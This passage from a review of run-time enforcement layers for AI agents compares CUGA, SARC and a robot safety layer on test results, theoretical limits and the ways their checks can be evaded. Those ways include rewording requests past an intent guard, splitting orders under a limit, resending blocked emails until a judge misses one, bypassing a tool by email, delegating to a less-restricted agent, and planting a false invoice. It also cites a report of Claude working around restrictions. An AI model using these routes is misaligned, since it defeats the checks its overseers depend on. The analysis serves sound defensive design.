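CUGA relies more on the model following instructions. Two of its five components, Playbook and Tool Guide, insert instructions into the prompt or the tool descriptions, and the model can fail to follow them. The Intent Guard blocks requests, but only those it recognises. In the demonstration, a user asks the agent to "delete every contact in CRM", the customer database, and the guard stops the request before the model receives it. The presenters then suppose that a reworded request gets past the guard and the model writes code to delete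 a database. The Tool Approval component finds the tool in the code and waits for a person to confirm. This second check is harder to evade because it examines what the agent is about to do, not how the user phrased the request, but it covers only the tools that someone has put on its list.

The robot layer can also change an action instead of refusing it. If a robot requests to pick up an object in a room shared with people, the layer reduces the force and speed of the grasp. If someone then comes too close, it pauses the arm and signals a person to take over. Each skill needs a declaration of its permissions, risk level and method of reversal. A learned policy that turns camera images directly into movements has no list of skills to declare, so the layer could not govern it without changes.

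### How well they did in tests

Besanson simulated 50 sequences of 1,000 purchase orders, with a typical order of about €4,900 and an agent rewarded for spending as much as possible:

| Type of control | Large orders placed without approval | New suppliers not reviewed | Orders placed while over the 24-hour threshold | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the log afterwards | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 | 0 |
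| Filtering the model's text | 19.4 | 132.7 | 947.4 | 0 |
| Fixed check on large orders | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 | 0 |
| Generic rule engine | 0 | 0 | 937.1 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 160.2 |

The simple check on large orders did as well as SARC on the hard rule. SARC did better on the spending threshold only because no other system had a slowdown rule. Besanson expects a generic engine with the same rule to do about as well. People would need 16 hours to handle the 160 cases at six minutes each.

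These zeros assume perfect checks. In a second experiment, Besanson made the check overlook some large orders and made enforcement fail at random. The last column below multiplies the 26.8 large orders by the chance that at least one of the two errors occurs:

| Check overlooks | Enforcement fails | Large orders that got through | Expected from multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
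| 1% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.66 | 3.89 |

The remaining violations grow in proportion to the errors in the enforcement layer, as Besanson concludes. Besanson adds that they do not depend on how often the environment offers a chance to break the rule, but this holds only if the layer makes no errors. The experiment kept the mix of orders fixed, but multiplying the error rate by the number of large orders implies that twice as many large orders would lead to twice as many violations, so an agent that tries to break the rule more often will succeed more often.

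CUGA is the only one of the three that its developers tested with real language models. Shlomov and colleagues used 27 health-insurance tasks (OAK) and 26 office tasks (BPO). Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and they determine the cost:

| Tasks | Model | Solved without rules | Solved with rules | Tokens without rules | Tokens with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAK | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 26,200 | 40,000 |
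| OAK | GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 28,200 | 44,000 |
| OAK | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 44,000 | 85,000 |
| BPO | GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2% | 82.3% | 3.7 million | 6.6 million |
| BPO | GPT-4.1 | 28.5% | 66.2% | 2.7 million | 8.8 million |
| BPO | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% | 68.5% | 6.2 million | 9.0 million |

These are large gains in task success, but they don't show how many forbidden actions the system stopped. In a further test on the office tasks, success rose from 46.2% with no rules to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. Four of the five rules were Playbooks and one was a Tool Guide, so all five were instructions to the model. Under one rule, for example, the agent should answer a question about the usual number of candidates with an average, dividing 2,913 candidates by 40 vacancies. Each rule corrects a mistake the agent had made on these same tasks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.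 The only evidence for CUGA's blocking components is the demonstration.

The robot layer ran in a simulator with a robot arm on a mobile base, in 1,000 trials per method. It stopped 96.2% of unauthorised requests and no legitimate ones. Two simpler filters, modelled on earlier systems, stopped exactly as many. When the simulator introduced problems such as excessive force after an action had started, the robot layer caught 61.3% of them and the filters caught none.

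That 61.3% is largely an input to the simulation. The researchers gave the monitor a detection probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the setting, and these average 0.6. They acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the monitor detected people coming too close in only 24.8% of cases, because it checks for people only in the setting meant for shared spaces. The layer blocked every risky request that lacked human approval, but software generated the approvals at random, so the test involved no human judgement.

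None of this is field evidence. In the SARC and robot tests, software drew the proposals at random, so no agent looked for a way around a block. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that in most of the unintended actions the company found, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Benchmarks with language models

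Other researchers have tested enforcement on agents that use language models. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks on tool calls can raise task success as well as safety. On its benchmark, a forbidden action could silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible to finish, so blocking the action also kept the task possible. In Pac-Man, by contrast, obeying the rule lowered the score.

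Exact checks still depend on correct rules. *Soteria* (2026) combines formally verified plans with run-time checks and covers airline, retail and general office tasks with four language models. While auditing the results, its developers had to correct wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that its logic rules always give the same answer for the same facts, but that this answer can be wrong. It also reports encouraging results with a language model as the judge, provided that the model receives standardised facts, explicit guidance and a fixed answer format instead of raw code.

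Results from different systems are hard to compare. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that designers usually test their systems on their own benchmarks, and mostly against attacks. Testing systems on the same recorded runs would be an easy way to compare them, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses recorded runs from two security benchmarks, one of which has published 36,700 runs. But a recording doesn't show what the agent would have done if an action had been blocked. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that when blocking changes an agent's later proposals, data from runs without blocking may not be enough to determine how safe and useful the blocked agent would be.

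### Guarantees that survive

Ray also works out which rules an overlay can enforce perfectly when it has exact facts. As with shields, this means that no violation gets through and the overlay never disturbs an agent that would have complied anyway. A rule qualifies if every violation happens at a definite step and the overlay can store enough of the history to recognise that step.

Spending limits qualify. The purchase rule has a gap, because an agent could split the €62,000 order into two orders of €31,000, each below the limit. To close it, the overlay keeps a running total for each supplier and day and allows an order of v euros only if

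total so far + v ≤ limit

If the limit is €50,000, the overlay allows the first order, which brings the total to €31,000, and stops the second, which would bring it to €62,000. The rule "send nothing after the user withdraws permission" also qualifies, since the overlay only has to store whether the user has withdrawn permission.

The overlay can enforce these rules without a model of the environment because it can always do nothing. Refusing an order never breaks a spending limit, whereas a car that does nothing near a cliff goes over the edge, so its shield has to look ahead. The option of doing nothing also prevents the deadlocks that trapped Pac-Man, as long as all the rules are bans. Inaction can still break a duty to answer complaints, and a robot that freezes while holding a load may drop it.

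An overlay can't reliably enforce some simple-sounding rules. One of Ray's examples is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the overlay can't know whether a confirmation will come. If it allows the payment, it can't take it back, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed. A designer can often avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

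The guarantee also assumes that every action passes through the overlay. An agent with access to email could order the laptops by writing to the supplier, without calling the purchasing tool. Besanson therefore ranks the places to put a rule, from weakest to strongest: the prompt, the code around the agent, the tool itself, and infrastructure outside the agent's reach. For example, if the company's payment system blocks large sums without approval, it stops the payment even when the agent ordered by email, though the company may still owe the supplier.

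Delegation creates another gap, because an agent that may not place large orders could pass the job to a second agent without that limit. SARC makes the second agent inherit the first one's rules and gives it only the authority that both agents have. If the first may spend €50,000 and the second €200,000, the second may spend €50,000 on this job. Besanson has not yet tested this part of the framework.

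### Rules about meaning, intent and harm

The rule "Never email personal data to anyone outside the approved list" has one exact condition and one that needs judgement. Software can check the recipient against the list, but a fallible judge must decide whether the text contains personal data. Like the Blocker in the Atari experiments, the judge gives each email a score, and the choice of threshold trades missed violations against needless blocks. Ray proves that for any given information there is a best possible trade-off between these two errors. Combining judges cannot beat it without better information.

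The designer can still get a statistical guarantee by using a sample of known violations to set the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of violations gets through. The guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the sample, so it fails if someone deliberately rewrites violations to look harmless. If the chosen share is very small, the threshold may block everything.

Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the judge misses 5% of emails that contain personal data, and the agent rewords and resends each blocked email. If every version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the agent would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. A model that learns from each refusal could need fewer. SARC's main loop prevents these retries by ending the run when a proposal fails a hard rule at the gate, but this also ends runs in which the judge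 wrongly blocks a proposal.

Intent is harder still, because it may leave no trace in the call. Two orders of €31,000 from the same supplier could be an attempt to avoid the limit or the separate needs of two departments, and the calls would be identical. The running total enforces the limit in either case because it checks amounts rather than intent, so it also delays honest departments.

Harm often depends on facts outside the system. For example, whether a message from GRACE's imagined therapist harms a patient depends on the patient, and the overlay can't determine this from the message alone. It can enforce a substitute rule, such as requiring a clinician's approval before any message about medication, but this guarantees only that a clinician approved the message, not that it is harmless.

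Even exact facts can come from an unreliable source. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* notes that more discriminating rules use details of earlier steps, some of which an attacker can write into. For example, a rule might allow payments only to accounts named on an invoice the agent has opened. An attacker could satisfy this rule by sending the agent a false invoice. The overlay would need to record who supplied each fact and accept only sources the attacker can't control.
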